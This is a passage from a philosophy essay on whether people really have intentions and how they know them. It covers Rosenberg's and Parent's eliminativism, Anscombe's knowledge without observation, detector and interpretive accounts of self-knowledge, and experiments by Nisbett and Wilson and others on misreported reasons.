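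Unlike some other eliminativists, Rosenberg accepts conscious experience. He also accepts that his own thoughts, like everyone else's, *feel* as if they were about things. He denies only that this feeling is a good reason to think they are about things.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that consciousness directly reveals content, and Rosenberg discusses one of their examples. A listener hears someone say "dogs dogs dog dog dogs". At first this is probably just noise to her. Then she learns that "dog" can also be a verb meaning to follow or hunt, and she understands the words as a sentence, roughly that dogs followed by other dogs also follow dogs. When she hears it again, the sounds are the same but her experience is different. Horgan and Tienson say the difference is that her experience now has content.

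Rosenberg asks readers to try it and look more closely. He thinks one series of mental images, "or other tokens", runs through the mind the first time and a different series the second, and that this is the only difference. He treats "visiting relatives can be boring" the same way. Someone who takes it as being about going to see an aunt has different images from someone who takes it as being about an aunt who has come to stay.

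Galen Strawson, David Pitt and some other philosophers think that this leaves something out, because thinking has an experience of its own beyond images, inner speech and bodily feelings. Strawson compared a Frenchman with an Englishman who knows no French, both listening to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but only the Frenchman has the experience of understanding them. Pitt argued from self-knowledge. People can tell, without inferring it, that they are thinking rather than seeing, and which thought they are having. Pitt held that they could do this only if each thought had a distinctive feel.

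Rosenberg could answer that the Frenchman simply has more images. We can partly test this answer. Suppose a listener is told that "dogs dogs dog dog dogs" has to do with dogs chasing dogs, and she pictures a pack running across a field. A minute later she works out the grammar, still picturing the same pack. If her experience changes at that moment, as I suspect many people's would, then images don't account for the whole difference.

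Rosenberg's phrase "or other tokens" makes his view harder to test, because almost any change in experience could count as a token unless he says what these tokens are.

Pitt's argument would not persuade an eliminativist, since it starts from the claim that people know which thoughts they are having. Rosenberg asks how a feeling could be about anything beyond itself, even if thoughts have a distinctive feel. A pain in the foot seems to point to the foot, but he thinks people learn that connection from other experiences and from behaviour. He would say the same of any feeling that seemed to point to a postbox.

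The appeal to experience is even weaker for intentions. At five o'clock the woman may picture the postbox and say "must post that" to herself, but she could do both while only toying with the idea. Deciding may feel different from toying, but she then spends a quarter of an hour thinking only about an invoice, and she still intends to post the letter. So for most of the time that she has the intention, there is nothing it feels like to have it. A distinctive experience of thinking might show that some conscious thoughts have content, but getting from there to intentions would take a further argument.

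### Parent's error theory

Anyone who claims that thoughts have no content has to explain why people are so sure that they do. Rosenberg suggests that the illusion was useful. On his account, early humans near the bottom of the food chain had to cooperate to survive, and they cooperated better when they treated one another as having beliefs and desires. This might explain why the illusion spread, but not how it arises in one person. Parent tries to explain that in his 2022 draft. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, still lists no journal or book for it.

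Parent begins with how people learn to talk about the world. Programmers can train an artificial neural network to produce "cat" when it receives "purring" and "long whiskers". If it produces "dog" instead, they adjust the connections to make that mistake less likely. Parent supposes that people learn to say "I am sitting by the fire" in a broadly similar way. Backpropagation, the usual method of adjusting artificial networks, is biologically doubtful because it seems to require signals to travel backwards along nerve fibres. Parent hopes that brains achieve the same result by other means.

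He then adds a rule for talking about oneself:

*When you are in a state that disposes you to say "p", go into a state that disposes you to say "It appears to me that p".*

To follow this rule, a speaker needs a mechanism that responds to her own dispositions, but the mechanism need not represent them. A metal detector similarly responds to metal without having thoughts about it. Suppose that sitting by the fire disposes her to say "I am sitting by the fire". The mechanism responds to that disposition by making her disposed to say "It appears to me that I am sitting by the fire". She is sincere when she says this, even though the process does not require an appearance with content.

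An obvious objection is that if English speakers teach one another to say "It appears to me that *p*" in exactly these circumstances, then surely the sentence is true in these circumstances. Parent answers that a whole community can agree on when to say something and still be wrong every time. Suppose the ancient Greeks all agreed that "Zeus is near" is true whenever thunder is audible. They would say it sincerely during every storm, but it would be false because Zeus does not exist.

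The comparison works only if talk of appearances, like talk of Zeus, commits speakers to more than the circumstances that prompt it. "Zeus is near" implies that there is a god who can hear prayers and hold grudges. If the Greeks had meant only that there was thunder, they would have been right. Parent thinks talk of appearances does commit speakers to something more, because an appearance can be accurate or inaccurate, whereas a disposition to speak is only triggered or not. He says he can't defend this claim in the paper.

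Familiar optical illusions are a bigger problem for the rule. Someone who has measured two lines and knows they are equal isn't disposed to say "one line is longer", but she will still say that one *appears* longer. Parent allows that his rule doesn't cover every use of "it appears", but this use is hard to set aside because it is where people most need the word. He could suppose that her knowledge suppresses a disposition to say "one line is longer", but he would then need evidence that such suppressed dispositions exist. He offers no experiment to show that speakers follow the rule, so the rule is only a possible explanation.

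Parent gives another reason to distrust introspection on this subject. Evolution might have made people good at noticing where it hurts or whether they are hungry, but being right about whether propositional attitudes exist gave no similar advantage. That seems true of the philosophical question. But "I intend to post this letter" is not a philosophical claim, and a creature that lives by cooperating benefits from being able to tell others what it is about to do.

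### A parallel rule for "I intend to"

Parent extends his theory to "I judge that *p*", where a disposition to say "*p*" can again be the trigger. He doesn't discuss "I intend to". The simplest parallel would be:

*When you are in a state that disposes you to say "I will do A", go into a state that disposes you to say "I intend to do A".*

This rule would have people report intentions in cases where nobody does. A man with hay fever who walks into a garden is disposed to say "I will sneeze", but not "I intend to sneeze". The rule also misses some intentions that people do report. Bratman's absent-minded man intends to stop at the store on his way home, but he is not disposed to say that he will, because he knows he may forget.

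An eliminativist might replace the disposition to *say* that one will do A with a disposition to *do* A. This accounts for the absent-minded man only if he has some disposition to stop, and it does worse with habits. Someone who bites her nails whenever she is nervous is disposed to bite them before an interview, but she may sincerely say she intends not to.

A better trigger would be a state that settles whether to post the letter and guides the woman's later planning. This fits the examples, and the eliminativist needn't describe the state exactly, since a network can learn to respond to a pattern that nobody can put into words. But this state does everything Bratman says an intention does. The Greeks were wrong about Zeus because thunder does hardly anything they expected of a god. If the state behind "I intend to post the letter" does nearly everything people expect of an intention, it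 is much less clear that they are wrong to call it one.

The parallel rule therefore works less well than the original. Parent can say that people mistake a mere readiness to speak, which is plainly not an appearance, for an appearance. But a trigger that simple gives the wrong results for intentions, and one that gives the right results looks very like an intention. An eliminativist can still reply that this trigger has no content and so is not an intention. That reply depends on the general case against content, to which the account of how people learn to say "I intend to" adds little.

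### Whether an appearance can be merely apparent

Some philosophers think no theory of this kind could succeed, because seeming to have an appearance is the same as having one. If a man seems to have an appearance of being by a fire, then he does have that appearance, even if he is in bed. Parent notes that Márton and Tőzsér championed this point in a 2013 defence of folk psychology. John Searle similarly said of consciousness that "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

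Keith Frankish, who denies that experiences have the felt qualities people credit them with, has an answer to Searle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people *represent* themselves as having greenish experiences without having them. Rosenberg can't give this answer because his position is almost the reverse. He accepts that people have the experience but denies that anything in the mind represents anything.

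Parent answers that the objection takes for granted what is in dispute, since "It seems to me that it appears to me" already describes the man as having a state with content. Both sides can agree that he confidently *says* that there is an appearance. Parent explains his confidence by saying that people don't normally distinguish between appearances and apparent appearances. They learn to treat being disposed to say "It appears that *p*" as good enough grounds for saying it, so it seems to them that they can't go wrong. This account is consistent, and it explains why the objection is so tempting. But someone who feels sure that there is more to his experience than words and dispositions to use them will still think that the account leaves out what it was meant to explain.

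Even if awareness of intending were an illusion, the illusion would still establish intentionality, the property of being about something, as Burge's self-verifying thoughts do. It would not establish that anyone has intentions. A man might have the impression that he intends to learn Portuguese when he doesn't, but that impression would still be about learning Portuguese.

### Whether eliminativism refutes itself

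A better-known objection is that nobody can put forward eliminativism without refuting it. C. D. Broad made a version of it in 1925, arguing that anyone who thinks people misjudge their own minds assumes that there are misjudgments, which are themselves mental states. Lynne Rudder Baker, in *Saving Belief* (1987), called the danger "cognitive suicide". In the usual version, an eliminativist is asked whether she believes that there are no beliefs. If she says yes, there is at least one belief, and if she says no, she seems to have given up her view.

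Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, follows Churchland in replying that an eliminativist can refuse a question about what she believes, because it assumes that she has beliefs, which she denies. She can still answer "no" when someone asks whether there are any beliefs. Churchland parodied the charge that eliminativism refutes itself, using the example of vital spirit, which people once thought living things had and dead things lacked. A defender of vital spirit might have told a sceptic that his view refuted itself, because if he were right he would be dead and his words would mean nothing. This would obviously have been a bad argument. Lycan, who opposes eliminativism, also regards the self-refutation charge as hopeless.

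The parody is effective against the charge that an eliminativist must believe what she says. But biologists eventually explained how something can be alive without vital spirit, and eliminativists similarly need to explain how someone can be *wrong* without having a false thought or sentence. Rosenberg especially needs this explanation because he calls the awareness of content an illusion. In an illusion, something ordinarily seems to be so when it isn't, and that kind of seeming has content.

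Rosenberg deals with this in a footnote. He says that "illusion" should here describe behaviour that fails to match real features of the surroundings. But a cough doesn't match any feature of the surroundings, and it isn't an illusion. To tell the two apart, he would have to say that illusory behaviour is *supposed* to match something, perhaps because evolution or learning shaped it to. Shea's account of representation would let him say that. But if a state can be supposed to match the world and fail to, it is at least close to having content. Rosenberg can insist that this isn't the rich content of everyday beliefs and intentions, but then his conclusion is only that thoughts lack that rich content, not that they lack all content.

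Paul Boghossian developed a more general form of the charge in 1990. He takes the content of a belief to be its truth condition, meaning how things would have to be for the belief to be true. He says the best arguments against mental content apply just as well to the content of language, because they don't depend on anything specific to the mind. An eliminativist who accepts them has to say that no sentence has a truth condition, including her own statement of that view.

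A common reply is that "true" doesn't name a substantial property. On this *deflationary* view, to say that "snow is white" is true is just to say that snow is white. The eliminativist can then call her own view true without attributing content to any sentence. Boghossian answers that if this is all there is to truth, every meaningful declarative sentence is a candidate for truth, and she cannot say that some such sentences lack truth conditions.

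Rosenberg and Parent respond differently. Rosenberg thinks that nobody understands truth well enough to base a decisive objection on it. Philosophers have struggled for centuries with the liar paradox, in which the statement "what I am now saying is false" seems to be true if it is false and false if it is true. Rosenberg doesn't want to rely on the deflationary view himself, because he needs to say that neuroscience describes reality better than folk psychology does. He therefore proposes that successful theories share some property, "eurt" ("true" backwards), that explains their success, and that scientists should try to find out what it is. This is more a research programme than an answer. A theory counts as successful when its predictions come true, so he also needs a way to describe success that does not rely on truth.

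Parent accepts the deflationary view and concedes that an eliminativist who holds it can't be a realist, in the full philosophical sense, about anything, including neuroscience. She can call it true that there are synapses, but only in the sense in which it may be true that a certain comedian is funny. Parent tries to recover some of the difference between neuroscience and folk psychology by treating folk psychology as a story. "Some actions are caused by beliefs" can be true according to the story, as it is true according to folklore that Santa Claus wears a red suit, whereas a sentence about a chemical at a synapse can be true without a story. This avoids contradiction, but giving up full realism about neuroscience weakens the view's main attraction, which was that science shows how the mind really works.

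The charge can also be about intentions in particular. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker who means something by a sentence intends her audience to believe it, and to do so partly because they recognise that intention. If he is right, an eliminativist who means what she says has at least one intention. Rosenberg replies that communication can work without intentions. He relies on a model that David Lewis devised and Brian Skyrms developed. In this model, one creature observes something and sends a signal, another receives the signal and acts, and both benefit if the act suits what the first observed. Skyrms showed, with proofs and computer simulations, that natural selection can turn random signals into a working signalling system even among creatures as simple as microbes.

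So signals can coordinate behaviour without anyone intending anything by them. Rosenberg hopes the same approach will eventually explain human sentences, but he presents this as work still to be done. When the woman tells a colleague she is leaving early because of the letter, she chooses her words to suit what he already knows, and if he looks puzzled she tries different ones. Grice's theory explains her behaviour by saying that she intends him to understand, but an account of microbes signalling to one another does not yet explain it.

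## How people know their own intentions

While the woman is working on an invoice at a quarter past five, a colleague asks whether she is going straight home. "No," she says, "I'm going to post a letter." She answers at once, without looking in her bag. Step 1 of the argument is that she *knows* she intends to post it, and philosophers disagree about how she could know this.

Roche (2013), in *Self-Knowledge*, uses two terms from the philosopher Alex Byrne to describe what needs explaining. A person's access to her own intention seems *privileged*, because she can know it better than other people can, and *peculiar*, because she seems to have a way of knowing it that they lack. Roche adds that having more of the kind of evidence other people have would not make her access privileged. Someone who learned of her intentions only by watching herself would have more evidence than anyone else,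 since she is always present, but her knowledge would be of the ordinary kind.

One answer is that a person needs no method for knowing what she intends. William Alston called a belief self-warranted if nobody can hold it without being justified in holding it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes, on introspection, that she intends to go to a faculty meeting. Other people might convince her that she is wrong, but until they do she has no reason to give up the belief, and it would be odd to ask her how she knows. André Gallois objected that calling the belief self-warranted explains nothing, because it only says that her justification doesn't rest on evidence, which was the puzzle to begin with. The answer also falls short of step 1, which claims knowledge, because a justified belief can be false.

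### A mechanism that detects intentions

A more informative answer is that awareness of one's own mind works something like perception. The philosopher David Armstrong defended this view in 1968, and philosophers often trace it to John Locke. On this view, the woman's intention causes a separate state, her awareness of that intention.

Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, describe how such a mechanism might work. They assume that to have a belief or desire is to store a representation in a particular way. To believe that the postman empties the box at six is to have a representation with that content in what they call the Belief Box. The Belief Box stands for the causes and effects that beliefs share and desires lack, not for a place in the brain. A "Monitoring Mechanism" copies a representation from the Belief Box, puts the copy into the frame "I believe that ___", and places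 the result back in the Belief Box. Nichols and Stich say the mechanism would work in much the same way for intentions. It would copy the woman's stored representation of posting the letter into the frame "I intend to ___", giving her a belief about herself that she can report to her colleague.

This mechanism only detects mental states. Nichols and Stich think that people explain and predict their own behaviour with the same theory of mind they apply to others, so the woman could be right that she intends to post the letter but wrong about why. She could also be wrong about the intention itself, either because the mechanism fails or because her theory of mind produces a conflicting belief about what she intends, for instance because she thinks of herself as someone who answers letters promptly. Nichols and Stich leave open whether that belief or the mechanism's output would then guide what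 she says. Armstrong would have accepted the possibility of error, since he thought it made sense to speak of gaining knowledge only where one could be mistaken.

It is harder to explain how the mechanism chooses the right frame, which raises Bernecker's doubt again about whether people can tell an intention from a wish by introspection. Roche argues that the perceptual view commits its defenders to a claim they had overlooked about how the brain realises propositional attitudes. For the mechanism to write "I intend" in the right cases, intentions presumably must share some feature that it can respond to and that wishes lack. Neuroscientists may or may not find such a feature.

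If people have a mechanism of this kind, the woman's answer is evidence of a separate state, much as a smoke alarm going off is evidence of smoke. Step 1 is then quite plausible, because a belief produced by a reliable mechanism is a good candidate for knowledge. But Nichols and Stich assume that the stored beliefs and desires exist, and say they won't defend the assumption. An eliminativist could accept a mechanism of nearly the same design. The one in Parent's error theory differs mainly in having no content to copy. The woman can't tell from the output which mechanism she has.

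### Knowledge without observation

Anscombe thought it was a mistake to look for anything like an alarm. She took the idea of knowledge without observation from Wittgenstein. According to *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, his example was a person's knowledge of how her limbs are arranged, which she has without looking. Anscombe extended the idea to intention. She noticed that people sometimes also know the cause of a movement without observation. A man who jumps when a face appears at the window can say what made him jump. When his leg jerks as he is falling asleep, he knows without looking that it jerked, but he could learn why only by investigating.

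Anscombe's best-known example is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the basket contains margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing the word on his list, but the shopper has bought the wrong thing and has to go back to the shelf. Philosophers now call this a difference in *direction of fit*, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. "I'm going to post a letter" is like the shopper's list. If the woman who says it still has the letter in her bag at midnight, the mistake is in what she did, whereas a colleague who told someone she would post it was mistaken in what he said.

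Some remarks about one's own future are predictions instead, such as a passenger's "I'm going to be sick." According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe distinguishes expressions of intention from predictions with her question "Why?", which asks for a reason for acting. The woman can answer that her sister is waiting for news, but the passenger can only give a cause, such as having eaten the fish.

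On this account, the woman knows what she is going to do and why. Anscombe called such practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands", a phrase she took from Aquinas. Ordinary knowledge, such as the detective's, comes from the things known. Many philosophers have found Anscombe's description baffling, because the woman doesn't get a letter into the box by saying that she will post it.

*Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* (Newstead, 2009) examines two attempts to make the idea less mysterious by treating actions as caused by intentions. Hanna Pickard suggests that people know what they are doing through their sense of their own bodies. This might explain how the woman knows that her arm is rising towards the postbox, but it can't explain what she knows at a quarter past five. Feedback from the muscles takes some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, and an action that hasn't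 begun provides none. Newstead's example is a teacher who has planned what to write on the board and knows what it will be before she starts.

The other attempt appeals to reliability. If the woman intends to post the letter and is aware of that intention, and if intentions like hers reliably lead to action when nothing interferes, then she can know that she is going to post it. Newstead objects that a causal account is foreign to Anscombe's thinking. The account also doesn't help with step 1, because it assumes that the woman is aware of her intention and explains only how she gets from knowing what she intends to knowing what she will do.

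According to Newstead, Anscombe thought that intending and doing were connected more closely than cause and effect. If people who "intended to post letters" hardly ever posted any, we would have no reason to call what they had an intention to post letters. The agent's own account of her purpose also helps determine which action she is performing intentionally. Both claims make it hard to imagine people being widely mistaken about what they are doing, though they allow occasional mistakes.

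Pacherie, in *Conscious Intentions*, sets out David Velleman's reading of Anscombe, on which an intention amounts to knowledge of an action because it reliably brings the action about. If the intention is unreliable, the person doesn't know what she is doing, and if she happens to do it anyway, she does it by accident, not intentionally. On this reading, Bratman's absent-minded man, who may well drive past the store, doesn't know that he is going to stop there. Yet he still seems to know that he *intends* to. A detector could explain this, since it could register his intention however forgetful he was. His knowledge is much harder to explain if people know their actions, rather than their intentions, without observation.

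This matters for step 4 as well. Newstead quotes Rosalind Hursthouse, who as a student thought *Intention* had the wrong title, because it explained intentional action and left her wondering what an intention was. After years of rereading it, she decided the beauty of the account was that it removed the need to ask. If she is right, the woman's answer to her colleague can express knowledge without being a finding about anything inside her. An eliminativist then can't object that she has poor evidence for an inner state, because she hasn't claimed to have any evidence, but a defender of the argument can't use her answer as evidence for one either.

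### Settling the question

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, made a related observation about belief in 1982. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider armies and treaties, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be one, rather than looking into your mind for a belief about it. Evans wrote that one's eyes are "directed outward – upon the world". Roche calls accounts of this kind *extrospective*. They are attractive because they explain how people can learn what they think without an inner detector, using the abilities they already use to think about everything else.

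For intention, the outward question is what to do. The American philosopher Richard Moran holds that people can often know their attitudes by making up their minds. If the colleague had asked at five to five, before the woman had given the letter any thought, she might have considered her sister, the time and the rain, and answered "yes, I'm going to post it". Weighing these reasons for and against posting it would have both produced her intention and given her the right to report it.

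This account fits the earlier conversation well but not the one at a quarter past five, because by then she has already decided. If she weighed the matter again whenever anyone asked, she would lack the kind of settled plan that Bratman describes. It seems more likely that she remembers her decision or still has it in mind, and a defender of this account then has to explain how she knows the decision still stands.

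Another difficulty is that judging an action best is not the same as deciding to do it. A man can conclude that he ought to see a dentist and have no intention of going, and a traveller can decide to take the 5.40 train without thinking it better than the 5.50. The philosopher Sarah Paul therefore gives the central role to the decision itself. On her account, a person decides what to do and then ascribes what she has decided to herself as her intention.

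Even a decision doesn't guarantee an intention. The man with his January plans to learn Portuguese may go through something very like deciding without changing his later planning. Roche finds a similar gap for belief. He thinks Byrne's account relies on a contentious assumption about how judging something relates to believing it, and he develops an alternative that he extends to intention. So although the woman's decision is normally a good basis for saying what she intends, she could have decided in this sense and still be wrong.

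Byrne stays closer to Evans and has people begin with a fact about the future. His rule is roughly that if you will do something, you should believe that you intend to do it, unless your belief that you will do it rests on evidence. This resembles the rule an eliminativist might offer for "I intend to". Because of the exception, the rule doesn't lead the man with hay fever to say that he intends to sneeze, since he expects to sneeze only because gardens have made him sneeze before. The rule still gives no answer for the absent-minded man, who doesn't believe that he will stop.

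Whichever version is best, someone who learns what she intends by deciding has not discovered a state that already existed. This changes the argument from self-knowledge, because the woman who has just made up her mind isn't relying on an impression of intending, as the speaker in the twins example relied on a girl's looks, so a critic has no such evidence to challenge. The woman can still deduce from "I intend to post it" that somebody intends something. But an eliminativist who denies that anyone has intentions will also deny that anyone makes the kind of decisions that produce them, and she has nothing else to show him.

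### Intentions that bring awareness with them

Sydney Shoemaker, another American philosopher, went further and argued that people need no method to know some of their own mental states, by which he meant beliefs and desires. In the version of his thesis that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, anyone who has such a state, and can conceive of herself as having it, will be aware of having it, at least if she reflects. His argument relies on G. E. Moore's puzzle about sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", which could easily be true but which a rational person can't sensibly assert. Shoemaker argued that a rational person who believes that it is raining will avoid such thoughts, so having the belief ensures that she takes herself to have it.

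The puzzle doesn't apply as neatly to intention, because "I'm going to sneeze, but I don't intend to" makes sense. Planning provides a better case. When the woman turns down a lift because she has a letter to post, she uses her intention as a reason for refusing. It is hard to imagine that she could do this, understand the word "intend", and have no idea that she intended to post the letter.

Armstrong described a truck driver who "comes to" after a long stretch of night driving and realises that he has not been aware of what he was doing, though he must have been guiding the truck round the bends all that time. The proviso about reflection lets Shoemaker say that the driver would have known what he was doing if he had thought about it. A lover who has thought at length about her feelings and still doesn't realise that she is jealous is harder for Shoemaker to explain. Some intentions, such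 as an intention to hurt someone, may also go unrecognised after long reflection.

Shoemaker's view conflicts with the idea of a detector. If an intention and the awareness of it were separate states, the mechanism linking them could break. A rational woman might then plan her evening around the letter but be able to learn what she intended only by watching herself. Shoemaker called such a person "self-blind" and argued that no such person could exist. Nichols and Stich think that roughly this kind of damage may occur. On their account, an illness could impair awareness of one's own mind but spare the ability to read other people's, or the reverse, and they suggest that this may happen in certain cases of schizophrenia and autism.

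The apparent absence of self-blind people may be weak evidence against detectors. Roche points out that people can also ascribe attitudes to themselves by the method that produces confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own mind. A person whose detector had failed might fall back on that method, get most of the answers right, and never notice the loss.

Even if Shoemaker is right, his thesis doesn't establish step 1. He argues that someone who has the state will be aware of having it, but the argument needs the converse, that someone who says she has the intention does have it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the first claim can be true without the second, because a person could be aware of every state she has and also believe she has a few that she doesn't.

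Akeel Bilgrami defended both directions in *Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2006), though only for responsible agents, people whom others can fairly resent. He thinks of beliefs and desires as commitments rather than tendencies to behave in certain ways. Someone who fails to live up to a commitment deserves criticism but still has the commitment. If intentions are like this, the would-be student of Portuguese does intend to learn the language every January, even though he fails to follow through by February. His self-ascription is then true, but only because this account sets a lower standard for having an intention. Churchland objects to inner states that are supposed to explain what people do, and this man's commitment explains nothing he does after January. The woman's commitment is presumably different, but her avowal alone doesn't show that it is.

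### Reading oneself as one reads others

The accounts so far all give the woman a way of knowing her intention that her colleague can't use. Carruthers (2009) denies that she has one in *How we know our own minds*. He thinks that people know their own attitudes by interpreting themselves with the same "mindreading" faculty they use to interpret others. The process is fast and unconscious, so it doesn't feel like interpretation. He developed the view in a 2011 book, *The Opacity of Mind*. Peters (2013) summarises and criticises the book in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*.

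Crude versions of this idea are easy to mock, and Nichols and Stich recall the joke in which one behaviourist meets another in the street and says, "You're fine. How am I?" They point out that people who are sitting still can say what they are thinking, and that psychologists have checked such reports. In one study, people had to say whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. They reported running through part of the alphabet in their heads, and the time they took matched the number of letters they reported. Nobody could have worked out what they were thinking just by watching them. Nichols and Stich also consider a version in which people interpret some further inner evidence, which the psychologist Alison Gopnik called "the Cartesian buzz", but they object that they have no idea what this evidence is.

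Carruthers accepts that people are directly aware of what they see and feel, and also of mental images and inner speech. The woman can therefore draw on the words "must post that" going through her head, a picture of the postbox and a twinge of guilt about her sister, as well as the envelope in her bag. On his view, her mindreading faculty uses these to produce the judgement "I intend to post the letter". His account can easily explain the alphabet study, because reciting letters silently is inner speech. It is harder for him to explain her prompt answer while she was in the middle of an invoice, because no such words, images or feelings were going through her head. He could say that the intention caused her words directly, and that she then understood them much as her colleague did.

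He argues that this theory explains the evidence best. People sometimes report intentions that they demonstrably did not have, and they feel just as sure of these as of any others, so the feeling of direct access is not evidence that they have it. Such errors are to be expected if people interpret themselves. The theory is also simpler, since everyone needs a mindreading faculty for dealing with others and a detector would be an additional mechanism. Peters notes that simplicity counts only if there is no independent evidence for that mechanism.

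An obvious objection is that people hear themselves decide, as when a smoker thinks "I'll stop smoking" and is directly aware of it. Carruthers agrees that the smoker is aware of the words but denies that they are the decision. A decision settles what to do and leads to action. The words will do neither unless the smoker understands them, takes them to apply to himself and has decided to do as they say. So the deciding is separate from the words, and unconscious. This is a serious challenge to Paul's account if she takes a decision to be a conscious event of this sort. Someone might reply that saying "I promise" also needs the right background to achieve anything, yet with that background, saying it *is* promising. But a promise binds even a speaker who never meant to keep it, whereas a smoker who says the words and never means to stop has not decided anything.

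Peters is sympathetic to the theory that people learn their intentions by interpreting their own behaviour, but thinks that two neurological disorders cause trouble for it. People with anarchic hand syndrome have a hand that performs complex actions against their will. One woman was mortified when, at a family dinner, her left hand put leftover fish bones into her mouth and later grabbed the ice cream her brother was licking. Such patients accept that the movements are theirs but deny that they meant to make them. In utilization behaviour, patients can't help using whatever is put in front of them. A man who sees a toothbrush in a doctor's office may start brushing his teeth and, when asked why, find nothing odd about it. If the theory is right, it is puzzling that only the second group accept what they do as intended.

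Carruthers could say that the mindreading faculty works normally in both disorders but receives different cues, perhaps because only the anarchic hand feels out of control. Peters finds it more plausible that the faculty itself is impaired in utilization behaviour. The disorder can follow damage to a part of the brain that seems important for understanding other people, and patients give strangely impersonal explanations, such as "I thought this was the thing to do". But one patient had both disorders at once, and was upset by the anarchic left hand but not by the right hand, which used whatever was nearby. Peters argues that if the patient's reaction to the left hand shows that the mindreading faculty is intact, and the reaction to the right hand shows that it isn't, then this faculty can't be the only way people learn of their intentions.

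The patient's case seems to me to be as much evidence against the diagnosis of an impaired faculty as against Carruthers's view. The patient has only one such faculty, yet disowned the movements of one hand and accepted those of the other, as we would expect if the two hands supplied different cues. Peters claims only that the combination is an interesting challenge, and the evidence comes from a single case.

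Peters's other criticism is of how Carruthers describes an experiment in which magnetic pulses to the brain influenced which finger people lifted. Carruthers says the participants claimed to have decided on that finger, but Peters points out that the published paper doesn't report this. Peters also cites a 1991 study by Itzhak Fried and colleagues, who applied weak currents to a region at the front of the brain that helps to prepare movements. Patients reported an urge to move a particular part of the body, and when the current was stronger, that part moved. Peters takes this as a sign that people sometimes experience their intentions directly. That may be true of the urge to move a hand now, but an intention to post a letter in half an hour is a different sort of state, and experiments on immediate movements won't show how people know of it.

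If Carruthers is right, step 1 can still be true. The woman knows by interpretation that her colleague is puzzled, and she can know in the same way that she intends to post the letter. Carruthers also doesn't deny that intentions exist. According to Peters, he concludes that there are no *conscious* propositional attitudes, but he explains the smoker's decision by appealing to unconscious ones. Someone can therefore deny that people have direct access to their intentions without doubting that people have intentions.

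However, the argument then no longer has a special starting point. The woman has cues her colleague lacks, since he can't hear her inner speech, but she interprets them with the same faculty and everyday psychology that he uses. If Churchland is right that this psychology is radically false, her reading of herself is no safer than her colleague's reading of her. Someone who doubts that intentions exist would then have no reason to trust her word over a good observer's, except that she has seen more of the evidence.

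## Experiments in which people misreport their intentions and reasons

Suppose the woman posts her letter and says afterwards that she took the long way home because she had intended since five o'clock to post it. She might have had no intention at all. She might have intended something else, such as avoiding a neighbour, or formed the intention only when she saw the postbox. Or she might have had it since five but taken that route out of habit. Psychologists have found errors like each of these, and Carruthers bases much of his case on them. Only the first error would make step 1 false in the way eliminativists need, because in the other cases she still had an intention.

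### Wrong reasons for real choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe the best-known of these experiments. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it, and some seemed to wonder whether the interviewer was mad.

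In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when the experimenters later asked for the name of a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the pair doubled the average rate of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

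People also credited influences that had no effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moved the readers were. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their responses using shared ideas about what usually causes them, rather than by observing the actual causes. The explanations are right when those ideas happen to fit. For example, someone who has just been punched by a stranger can correctly say why he dislikes the stranger.

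Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations where they expected mistakes, so these studies don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life. They add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also grant much of what step 1 requires. They say that nearly all psychologists and philosophers would credit a person with better knowledge of her emotions, evaluations and plans than an observer has, and that she may know whether she was pursuing a particular intention when an observer doesn't. But they deny that she can observe the processes that produce such states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly anyone ever thought people were infallible about outside influences on their reasoning.

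Critics doubt that the stocking study shows even an error about causes. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that shoppers were asked about the wrong cause. Suppose a shopper works along the row from left to right and prefers each new pair unless it is worse than the one before. If all the pairs are the same, she will end up with the right-most one. Its position matters only because it determines the order in which she looks, so she can truthfully deny having picked a pair for being on the right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a fair test of introspection. This criticism seems right about position, but a shopper who says her pair had the finer knit is still mistaken, since the pairs were identical.

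More recent evidence suggests that people often do know how they chose. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, gave each participant 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option had nine features, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. Participants then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these answers with weights they had estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. On average, the 147 decision scientists surveyed had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the homes.

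People might have worked out their weights by remembering what they had picked. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each choice record to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the choosers apparently had information the observers lacked. About half the participants in the home studies used only one feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when those participants were excluded. Unlike most shoppers, though, the participants knew from the start that they should attend to how they were choosing. The result makes it hard to argue from the stocking study that people generally don't know how they make decisions, although it concerns weights rather than intentions.

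### Defending a choice one did not make

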